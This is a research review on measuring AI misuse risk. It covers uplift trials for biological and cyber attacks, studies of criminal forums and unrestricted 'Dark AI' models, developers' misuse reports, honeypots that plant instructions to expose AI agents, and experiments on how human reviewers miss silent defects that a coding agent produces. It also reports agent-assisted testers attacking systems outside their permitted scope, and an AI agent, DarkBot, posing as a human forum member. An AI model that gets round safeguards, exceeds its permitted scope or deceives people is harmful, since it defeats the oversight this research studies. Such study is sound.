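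The main outcomes also differ, since novices at a computer got credit for each right answer, while the laboratory participants had to succeed at three tasks. A real gain on one task has little effect on that outcome if almost everyone fails another. Models may have helped with cell culture, but fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at the cloning.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. CSIS points out that the result covers writing a protocol, not producing anything.

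However, a trial at Amazon shows that models don't always provide uplift on written tasks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had 527 people with little or no relevant training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased model and others had a search engine. One group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met all three criteria, and the biological plans showed the least uplift.

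So the difference between work on paper and work at the bench doesn't fully explain when models help. A long plan is harder to copy from a model than a multiple-choice answer, but Amazon also used a different model and a strict rule, so its results can't separate these explanations. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked. The experts weren't told which plans had involved the model, but some may have guessed, since Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with models were longer and had more step-by-step lists.

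In response, Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c(1 − c) + m(1 − m)] ÷ (m − c)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one requires 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. The total of 860 is more than five times the number who took part in the laboratory trial.

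Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group because their pilot suggested that 19% would complete the core tasks without models and 40% with them. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The true rates were far lower. When 5% of people succeed without a model, groups of that size have 80% power only if the model raises success to about 20%.

A small trial with a null result can still rule out large effects, and its interval shows how large. The laboratory trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied the success rate on the core tasks by more than 2.62, or raised it by more than seven percentage points. It can't exclude a doubling, which would double H. When no participants succeed, dividing three by the number of participants gives a rough upper limit on the true success rate, so in a trial of 30 people the rate could still be about 10%.

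Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to state in advance how much uplift would be acceptable, and to claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. They also recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would then take about 715 people in each group. But their example of an effect worth planning for is a fivefold increase, and detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes fewer than 80 people in each group. The smaller trial would probably miss a model that doubled the number of successful attacks. Whoever commissions the trial should have to defend the choice of effect size in public, since it determines most of the cost.

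### A cyber trial from late 2026

A small trial is enough to detect a large effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, people who look for weaknesses in computer networks by breaking into them with the owner's permission. They paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair a coding agent, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network and report what they found.

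Experts rated how serious each weakness was, and each tester's score was the sum of these ratings. The average score was 65.95 with the agent and 26.75 without. The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest score, 158, came from someone without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent found weaknesses inside the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it, a difference of 50 percentage points and a ratio of 4.3. A rough 95% interval for the difference, ignoring the pairing, is 20 to 70 percentage points.

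The agent working alone scored 76, more than the average for either group, but it never reached the internal network. This is why Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Here the combination reached the internal network, which the agent couldn't do by itself and few people could. That may not hold for stronger models. GPT-6.2 Astra got through the Zero Energy network without human help, so a person working with such a model might add very little.

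Fifteen people with the agent and two without it attacked systems outside the permitted area. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but careless scanning might make an intruder easier to notice. If so, the agent could raise both s and d, and a trial with no defenders would record only the rise in s.

The effect is much clearer than in the biology laboratory, probably because all the work happens on a computer and the agent can carry out many steps itself. The participants were also experienced, so the result doesn't show how much the agent would help a beginner.

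Persuasion trials need a different design because they measure the effect on the audience. Researchers randomly assign readers to messages written with or without a model and measure how much their opinions change. According to Hong and colleagues, trials in political persuasion, education and software development have often produced results that benchmark scores did not predict.

### Whether trials should be routine

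Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift trials should become as normal as benchmark scores. AI developers already make promises about uplift. OpenAI, for example, has said it will track whether its models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats.

The existing studies are too patchy to test such promises. The same paper lists nine earlier public evaluations of harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and only one released its data. Two of the nine tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same kind of task, drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. One found a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 and the other a non-significant 1.5. If studies used common tasks and larger groups, readers could tell whether a change from one model to the next was real.

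The most obvious objection to these trials is that they take a lot of time and many people. The laboratory trial used more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. Amazon invited over 7,000 people to get its 527 participants, and then needed at least 2,800 expert ratings to score about 700 plans. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could do a first round of scoring for experts to check, though they warn that it might introduce its own bias.

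Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. If this worked, far fewer trials would be needed. But their table so far contains only nine published ratios, from several different tasks, which is far too few to show which benchmarks predict uplift. Researchers would first have to run many of the trials that the predictions are meant to replace.

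Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus or attack a working hospital, so they use harmless substitutes, such as the virus in the laboratory trial or the test network in the cyber trial. It is hard to know whether success with the substitute predicts success with the real thing. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks for similarity and checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on another. But checking this directly for a dangerous task would require measuring uplift on that task, so researchers can test the method only on pairs of safe tasks and assume that it extends to harmful ones.

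New models also come out faster than trials can be completed. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model that was 21 months old. For preprints, which researchers post before journal review, the median was three months. Researchers can reduce this delay by posting results early and by keeping the tasks, equipment and ethical approval ready for the next model. Late results still have some use for checking whether last year's predictions were right.

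The hardest objection to answer is that volunteers differ from real attackers. A real attacker may have a strong motive, years to practise and friends who can help, all of which the laboratory participants lacked, so a trial could understate the danger. A trial could also overstate the danger, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and no reason to fear the police. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it only makes the two groups similar to each other.

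Researchers can narrow the gap by testing several kinds of people. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The laboratory trial found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited more, but it could check this only for cell culture, and all its participants were close to beginners.

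The case for trials is strong when a new generation of models might cross a threshold that affects its release, but weak for minor updates. Running a small trial before each release would be the worst arrangement, because it would keep producing null results that seem reassuring but rule out very little.

### How far the 2025 result still applies

In the second half of 2026, both CSIS and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* were still citing the laboratory trial as evidence about physical work. But its upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models, and there is good reason to expect more uplift now. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use in the cloning task. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and people have had more practice with AI. In Anthropic's evaluations of a task about reconstructing a virus, which Vaccaro and colleagues list,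 the ratio rose from 1.32 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5.

Better answers from a model won't give a novice physical skill, so lack of that skill may remain an obstacle for longer than lack of knowledge. But AI systems can already plan experiments and run them on automated equipment, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. An attacker with access to such equipment would need less physical skill than the trial's participants did.

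The result for the internet group should stay relevant longer, because it doesn't depend on any model. About 7% of the novices in that group completed the core tasks. To detect a doubling of that rate with 80% power, a repeat trial would need about 320 people in each group.

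## Observing how real attackers use AI

Uplift trials show what volunteers can do with a model, but not whether criminals choose to use one. In work described by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, researchers argue for studying malicious actors' preferences and readiness to adopt new technology, as well as the models themselves. This research is mainly relevant to A, the number of attempts in the risk chain.

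Researchers cannot draw a random sample of attackers, so they rely on four kinds of evidence: criminals' forum posts, AI developers' findings from investigating accounts, logs from decoy computers, and records from police, courts and victims.

### Criminal forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the broadest study of forums so far. It uses CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. The archive's forums cover hacking, romance scams, cheating in video games and search-engine fraud, in which people push junk websites up Google's rankings to earn advertising money.

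The researchers searched for words such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from plain-language requests). If one post matched, they kept the whole thread, because replies often make no sense alone. This gave them 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They also searched for broad words such as "model" and "prompt", so a matching thread wasn't necessarily about AI.

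They then chose 3,203 threads to read. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and 300 across topics that a statistical model had identified. They used a language model to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to be about vibe coding or hacking with AI. Two people read the threads and developed themes as they went, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The random samples were essential. About 80% of the language model's picks were relevant, but its finer labels, such as whether a user had overcome a barrier, were almost always wrong. Its picks were also mostly about vibe coding, because the prompt had asked for that. The random samples contained other uses of AI that were far more common. A team that relied on the language model alone would have concluded that criminals mainly use AI to write code.

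Forum members experimented a lot and were fascinated by "Dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safety limits. But most of the discussion was requests for free access, speculation, and complaints that the code didn't work. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using these products to learn or to build working tools. The apparent makers of one product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

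Adoption, meaning routine use in a working scheme, was much narrower. It was most common in schemes that earn little from each victim or web page and so depend on volume, including junk websites, social media bots and some romance scams. People who could already program used ordinary chatbots to save time, often in their legitimate jobs. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability, and almost no discussion of agents running the business side of cybercrime. They explain this by saying that most cybercriminals use ready-made scripts, so the need to write code had never held them back.

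The team read another 575 threads for an update to 10 July 2026 and found that members had begun using Claude for general programming in large numbers from January, as legitimate programmers had. Beginners still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful. Others finished a piece of software with AI but couldn't make money from it.

The number of threads about a tool is a poor guide to how many people use it. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be a sign of success, because people stop asking for advice once a method works. Discussion of Dark AI has also declined since early 2024, but those threads suggest disappointment. The two declines look alike on a graph, so researchers have to read the posts to tell them apart.

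Anyone can join these forums, so the study doesn't cover invitation-only groups, and it wasn't designed to study organised crime or state hackers. Members have a reason to keep quiet about anything profitable they find, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

### What a count of listings shows

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied unrestricted models, which lack the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. It found that 32 of 16,106 listings from three underground forums, or about one in 500, concerned such models. The main uses were erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking.

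This ratio shows that people rarely advertised or discussed these models in those listings, but it does not show that one criminal in 500 uses them, because one listing might reach thousands of people or nobody. The ratio also depends on what else is on the forum, so more adverts for stolen game accounts would lower it even if the use of AI stayed the same.

More importantly, attackers can get unrestricted models for free. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, a public site where people share models. Experienced forum members were also teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to products such as WormGPT. If those lessons work, attackers could use AI more even as the number of adverts falls.

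The Hugging Face figures, by contrast, can overstate criminal use. The researchers identified most of the 11,598 unrestricted models by inference from their ancestry and training data. They then checked 84 at random, and all were unrestricted, so the error rate is probably below about 4%. But a model without safeguards isn't necessarily a criminal tool. The most popular one, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model released without moderation. Most people who downloaded it presumably had ordinary reasons. Neither the 32 listings nor the 19 million downloads can be used to estimate the number of criminal users.

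### Asking forum members questions

In *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) tried asking forum members questions instead of waiting for someone to mention the right subject. Their software, DarkBot, uses eleven cooperating AI agents to pick a relevant thread, write a question in the forum's slang, read the replies and decide whether to continue. DarkBot posts as an ordinary member and doesn't reveal that it is a machine.

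To test whether the questions made a difference, the researchers wrote 20 opening posts and published each one on two forums, with DarkBot joining the discussion on only one. Over seven days, they counted the useful items, such as technical clues about attacks, in other people's messages. They report an average of 3.85 more items in the threads that DarkBot joined, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 7.38, but the paper's totals of 223 items against 154 give a difference of 3.45 per pair. The questions seem to have helped on either figure, though the interval includes effects close to zero.

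DarkBot also posted 213 messages in 104 live conversations started by other people. It got at least one reply in 22 of the 33 threads it joined on one forum, but in only 16 of 57 on another. In one conversation, a person selling stolen data confirmed that they still had access to the victim's database. In one of the 20 matched threads, a member explained how they used Google's Gemini to help create fake accounts in bulk, and nothing comparable came up in the matching thread without DarkBot. This is a small piece of direct evidence that some criminals will describe their use of AI only if somebody asks.

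The replies need as much scepticism as any other forum post, since members may boast or lie to a stranger. Nobody publicly accused DarkBot of being automated, but some members may have suspected it and not replied.

Whether researchers should do this is open to dispute. Bossi and colleagues argue that asking for consent would be impractical and ruin the experiment. The forums are public, members expect to talk to strangers under false names, and the software is not allowed to impersonate a real person or encourage a crime. The university's ethics committee approved the study after a hearing, and the university published a general privacy notice on its website.

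Hardly any forum member would have seen that notice. The usual justification for studying forums without consent is also weaker for DarkBot. Hughes and colleagues cite British Society of Criminology guidelines that allow such research in publicly accessible communities, particularly when it is about collective patterns and not individuals. Their own study fits that description, since they only read posts, altered every quotation and didn't name the forums. But DarkBot got particular people to make new statements, some of which could expose them to prosecution.

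The study also used some private messages. The researchers barred DarkBot from private chats, but several members messaged it privately. The researchers read these messages after the deployment and reported what kinds of contact details they contained.

Deception of this kind also makes forums less useful as evidence. If many teams and police forces run such software, later researchers will count machine-generated questions, and the answers to them, as criminal discussion. The practice seems defensible only for a narrow question that reading the forum can't answer, with an ethics board's approval, a ban on using private messages, and a notice on the forum when the study ends.

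### Investigations by AI developers

Unlike researchers who study forums, AI developers can see what attackers ask a model to do. Investigators at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google look for accounts that break the rules, read their conversations, link accounts that seem to belong to the same people, and ban them. The companies then publish some of the cases.

An attacker appears in a company's misuse report only if the company catches them and finds the case interesting enough to write about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some that involved suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware companies and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable and novel and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Such a report can prove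 that a kind of misuse exists, but not how common it is.

Anthropic also tries to judge uplift in these cases from the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but without a comparison group this is largely guesswork.

A larger collection has a similar problem. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches their behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that the study recorded 13,873 actions, which works out to about 17 per account. But Anthropic chose these accounts from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail about them. An account banned after two requests leaves little to analyse, so the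 typical banned account probably did less. The sample is also likely to miss attackers who divide their work among several accounts or several companies' models.

#### What the operators did and what effect it had

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators appear to have run the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank whose leader, "Mia Clark", didn't exist. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. They also used it to write updates for their bosses, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). These updates discussed wages and hiring, which helped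 OpenAI conclude that the Russians controlled the centre. Local employees, rather than ChatGPT, wrote most of the centre's research, and they apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also generated social media comments in English and Persian.

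OpenAI scores the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few have risen above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. The evidence for the Russian score includes fact-checks and official denials. Bolivia's government, for example, denied a claim in a fake recording that it was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz. The Iranian articles often drew few comments, and the social media posts drew few likes or replies. One outlet that published the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people read them.

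An official denial proves that officials noticed a claim, but not that the public believed it, and it is even weaker evidence of what AI contributed. OpenAI's investigators thought both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The impact score covers the whole campaign, including the unwitting employees' work. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether the campaigns change public opinion.

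#### What each company can't see

An AI developer sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's models hadn't produced the institute's website, and 34 of 36 sampled articles had come from elsewhere online, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI could have learned little from ChatGPT logs alone about how the institute got its articles.

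Attackers also switch between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an actor whose operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI later linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic had exposed, so adding the two companies' cases would count that actor twice. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers appear in neither company's logs.

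Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. AI developers' incentives are more mixed, because they want to look vigilant without making their products look dangerous. In its *June 2026 Threat Report*, OpenAI described a campaign of Chinese origin against the construction of American data centres. OpenAI needs those data centres and so had a commercial reason to overstate the threat, which makes its finding of "no evidence of meaningful breakout" fairly credible. Readers could trust all such reports more if outside researchers could examine a random sample of banned accounts.

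### Decoy systems

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks like a poorly protected server but holds nothing of value. Legitimate users have no reason to connect to it, so almost every visit is a scan or an attack. Researchers record where each visitor came from, what commands they sent and when.

Telling an AI agent from a conventional script is harder. The researcher can change something unexpectedly and see whether the visitor adapts, measure the pauses between commands, or plant written instructions that a language model might follow but a script would ignore. None of these tests detects a person who asks a chatbot for each command and types it in.

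Decoys record attackers who never post on forums and whom no AI developer has caught. They also record failed attempts, which makes them the closest thing to a direct measure of A. But they mostly attract people who scan the internet for any weak machine. An attacker who has chosen a particular company has no reason to visit the decoy, and a skilled one may recognise it and leave. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a decoy elsewhere would have recorded nothing unless the agents had scanned it too.

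Attack totals depend heavily on how the decoys are set up. Doubling the number of decoys roughly doubles the number of attacks recorded, and a single program can connect to the same decoy thousands of times. It is better to report distinct attackers per decoy per day, and to leave one group of decoys unchanged for years so the figures stay comparable.

### Police, court and victim records

Court files can be the most detailed evidence about an individual attacker. If police seize a laptop, investigators may be able to read the suspect's conversations with a model, see the finished malware or fraudulent messages, and trace the money. But a case can take years to reach court, so the file may describe models that few people still use. Prosecutors also don't have to prove that a chatbot helped commit a fraud, so the file may not mention AI.

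Police interviews are quicker, and several of the studies that Hughes and colleagues review rely on them. Officers have seen many cases and can describe changes that no database records. But they mostly see crimes that victims report and offenders they manage to identify, and news stories about AI may influence their accounts.

Victim reports are much more numerous but, like the FBI's figures for business email fraud, they depend on whether victims noticed the AI. Surveys might do better to ask what people observed, such as whether a caller sounded like a relative, and let an investigator judge whether AI was used. Police forms could also record the basis for that judgement, since a chat log from a seized phone is much stronger evidence than a victim's suspicion.

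Some researchers avoid the problem by looking for a change in the total number of reports. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that compared reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that both had increased. This comparison includes victims who did not know AI was involved, but it also reflects everything else that changed at the same time, such as the price of cryptocurrency and people's willingness to report scams.

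### Why better detection can look like more attacks

All these sources miss attackers who keep quiet, avoid capture and never touch a decoy. The share they miss changes whenever detection improves, so researchers can't reliably use them to follow trends in how attackers use AI.

Suppose that an AI developer installs a better detection system at the end of the first year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
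| Malicious accounts | 1,000 | 800 |
| Chance of catching each one | 10% | 30% |
| Accounts banned | 100 | 240 |

The number of malicious accounts has fallen by a fifth, but the number of bans has risen by 140%. A newspaper that had only the ban figures would report a surge in attacks. If the new detection system is especially good at recognising Russian-language fraud, Russians will seem to be behind the apparent surge.

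To correct the figures, the company has to estimate its chance of catching an attacker. It can have trusted testers open accounts and imitate attackers, then count how many of them its investigators find. This works for familiar kinds of attack, but the testers can't imitate methods that nobody has discovered.

Another way is to compare two independent lists. If one method finds n₁ malicious accounts, another finds n₂, and m accounts appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

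N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

For example, suppose an automatic filter finds 100 malicious accounts, tips from other companies identify 60, and 20 appear on both lists. The filter caught 20 of the 60 accounts in the tips, or a third. If it also catches a third of all malicious accounts, there are about 300. This estimate assumes that an account's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. In practice, careless attackers tend to appear on both lists and careful ones on neither, so the true total is probably higher.

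### Slow adoption or hidden adoption

Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI hadn't seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026, and they advise governments and industry not to panic. They think real gains would be hard to hide, because criminals make money by selling tools and services to one another, so a useful AI method should soon produce sellers, guides and satisfied customers. Cybercrime forums contain plenty of such evidence for bots and junk websites, where AI evidently helps. Safeguards also seem to slow adoption. Since late 2024, forum members have complained that methods for getting round them are hard to find and often stop working within a week.

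The opposing view is that successful attackers have stopped talking in public. Bossi and colleagues argue that valuable discussions have moved from open forums to private channels, and some of the people DarkBot questioned wanted to continue in private. Attackers may also not need a market, since anyone can subscribe to a mainstream model. Forum members who asked for certain kinds of bot were told to use the AI companies' own agents. The spyware companies and suspected state groups in Anthropic's report had little reason to advertise on a public forum.

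Both readings may be right, but about different people. The evidence for slow adoption is good for ordinary members of open forums, at least for technical hacking, but weak for closed groups and states, where the best evidence comes from investigations that select striking cases. It is also becoming dated, since the forum data end in July 2026, before the AI Security Institute reported that two models could break through Zero Energy unaided.

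The most direct test would be to examine devices from a broad sample of people arrested for cybercrime, whether or not the police suspected them of using AI. If many had relied on models for months without mentioning it on any forum, that would be evidence that adoption is hidden. If most had tried a chatbot a few times and gone back to their old scripts, that would be evidence that adoption is slow. AI developers could run a similar check by giving independent researchers a random sample of banned accounts to match with forum profiles. Few matches would mean that forums reveal little about the people who misuse models, although attackers who use different names in different places would be hard to match.

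Prices offer indirect evidence, because competition should push down the price of criminal services if AI does much of the work. Forum members have reported falling prices for software work since January 2026, but legitimate freelancers face the same pressure, so this doesn't show that attacks have become cheaper. Hughes and colleagues suggest a more specific measure, the price of fake nude images of real people. If safeguards work, sellers need skill to get round them and can charge for it. A collapse in the price would be a warning that anyone can now make the images without help.

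## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI faults

Many organisations have a person check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. In the risk chain, this overseer's chance of catching a fault is part of d, the chance that someone stops the harm. Researchers can measure how reliable the overseer is by planting known faults in the output and counting how many the overseer catches.

### What effective oversight means

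The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. It counts oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

Overseers can guard against AI faults in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, they take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they spot a faulty output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, they rely on the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong, well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. An overseer who manages handovers well, because the system stops and asks for help, may still miss a plausible wrong answer.

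Appointing a person to oversee an AI system doesn't guarantee effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier research. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion or drunkenness would impair, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly.

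A log showing frequent activity is also poor evidence that an overseer was thinking about the AI's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One said that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever hadn't worked.

Overseers' self-reported confidence is also an unreliable measure of whether they have caught a fault. In an experiment by the same team, programmers supervised a coding agent. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

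### Running the experiment

Experiments on whether human reviewers catch an AI's faults should use tasks that resemble the reviewers' normal work, including the time they have for it. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to regrade every answer themselves, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They might have caught far more faults with a whole afternoon, but a university could have learned little from that result about checking under exam-season deadlines.

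The researcher then adds seeded errors, which are known faults placed among real or realistic work. These should include several kinds of error, ideally copied from the system's past failures. The recruiting system might overlook a required qualification, invent a previous job, or mark applicants down for a career break. Some errors should be obvious, and others should require the recruiter to open the application and compare it with the system's output. A single detection rate would mostly reflect the mix of errors the researcher chose, so the researcher should report the rate for each kind separately.

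Some randomly chosen recruiters judge the same applications without the AI, which shows how many of the mistakes recruiters would make anyway. Testing for synergy also requires the AI's score working alone.

Finally, the researcher scores three outcomes. Detection means the recruiter noticed the fault. Correction means the final decision was right, which doesn't always follow from detection, since a recruiter may notice an error and replace it with another. Wrongful override means the recruiter changed a sound output for the worse.

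The experiment needs more seeded errors than researchers might expect. If reviewers catch 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the reviewers could be dangerously unreliable or excellent. Showing many errors to very few reviewers, or one error to many reviewers, would also make the estimate look more precise than it is, because results from the same reviewer or the same error tend to be similar.

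### Detection, false alarms and prevalence

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a way of analysing how well people distinguish a signal from noise. It uses two rates:

- **Detection rate:** the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags.
- **False alarm rate:** the share of sound outputs that the overseer wrongly flags.

Either rate is easy to improve at the expense of the other. A nervous reviewer flags more of everything, which raises both. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well the reviewer tells faulty from sound outputs, whatever their readiness to flag:

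d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items therefore has a d′ of about 2.5. A reviewer who flags at random flags faulty and sound items at the same rate, which gives a d′ of 0. The formula assumes that the evidence for faulty items and the evidence for sound items follow bell curves of the same width. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers usually adjust the counts slightly when a rate is exactly either value.

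A reviewer with the same d′ who flags only 1% of sound items would catch about 56% of the faults. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm, and on prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are faulty.

The table shows what the first reviewer (80% and 5%) would do with 10,000 items at two levels of prevalence.

| | 10 items faulty | 5,000 items faulty |
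|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 8 | 4,000 |
| Faults missed | 2 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | about 500 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are right | under 2% | about 94% |

In many laboratory studies about half the items are faulty, so a participant who flags something is usually right. In a workplace where faults are rare, more than 98% of an equally skilled reviewer's flags would be wrong. Colleagues would soon complain about the delays, and the reviewer would have good reason to flag less. The share of faults caught in the laboratory, 80%, is therefore likely to be too high for such a workplace.

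False alarms can also do harm. If the reviewer introduces an error into a sound output in 2% of the 500 false alarms, that adds 10 errors, while the 8 detections prevent at most 8. The organisation would then have more errors than if it used the AI alone, although the effect on harm would depend on how serious each error was.

Researchers make faults common in these experiments because testing with rare faults requires many more items. To present 30 seeded faults at a rate of one in a hundred, they need 3,000 items and people willing to review them. A compromise is to run most of the study with common faults, repeat part of it with rare ones, and measure how far the detection rate falls.

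### Supervising a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, shows where checking fails. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each use a coding agent to write six short functions. Participants had to run automated checks before finishing, and had been told that these covered only basic functionality. The agent's first attempt was correct, contained a silent defect that passed the checks, or contained a visible defect that made them fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. Each participant saw each type twice, in a varied order.

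In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The researchers recorded what participants typed, what they ran and what they asked the agent. Smart glasses tracked their gaze and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing. After each task, participants rated how confident they were and how thoroughly they had checked.

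They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Most of the others did not result from doing nothing:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

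Participants resolved the remaining two defects in other ways, one by reading the code directly. The most common failure was running a check that wasn't relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, participants only reran an existing example, asked the agent to "check" its work, or did something equally general. In five tasks, they had proof of the defect on the screen and misread it. Participants checked something in 92% of cases, so a manager who only counted checks would have overestimated how well oversight was working.

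Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on all six tasks, while the share of silent defects resolved ranged from 8% to 75%. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work on different defects. People who caught one silent defect and missed the other generally said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. Gaze and heart rate were not reliable indicators. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they recognised and 5.8 on those they missed, though part of the difference may be time spent fixing the defects they found.

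After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, although their confidence hardly changed. One said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". This makes it hard to apply the 51% to ordinary work, where people don't expect traps. Practice may also have contributed to the rise.

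The effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. If the pattern holds, it is worrying because a good coding agent produces long runs of correct work.

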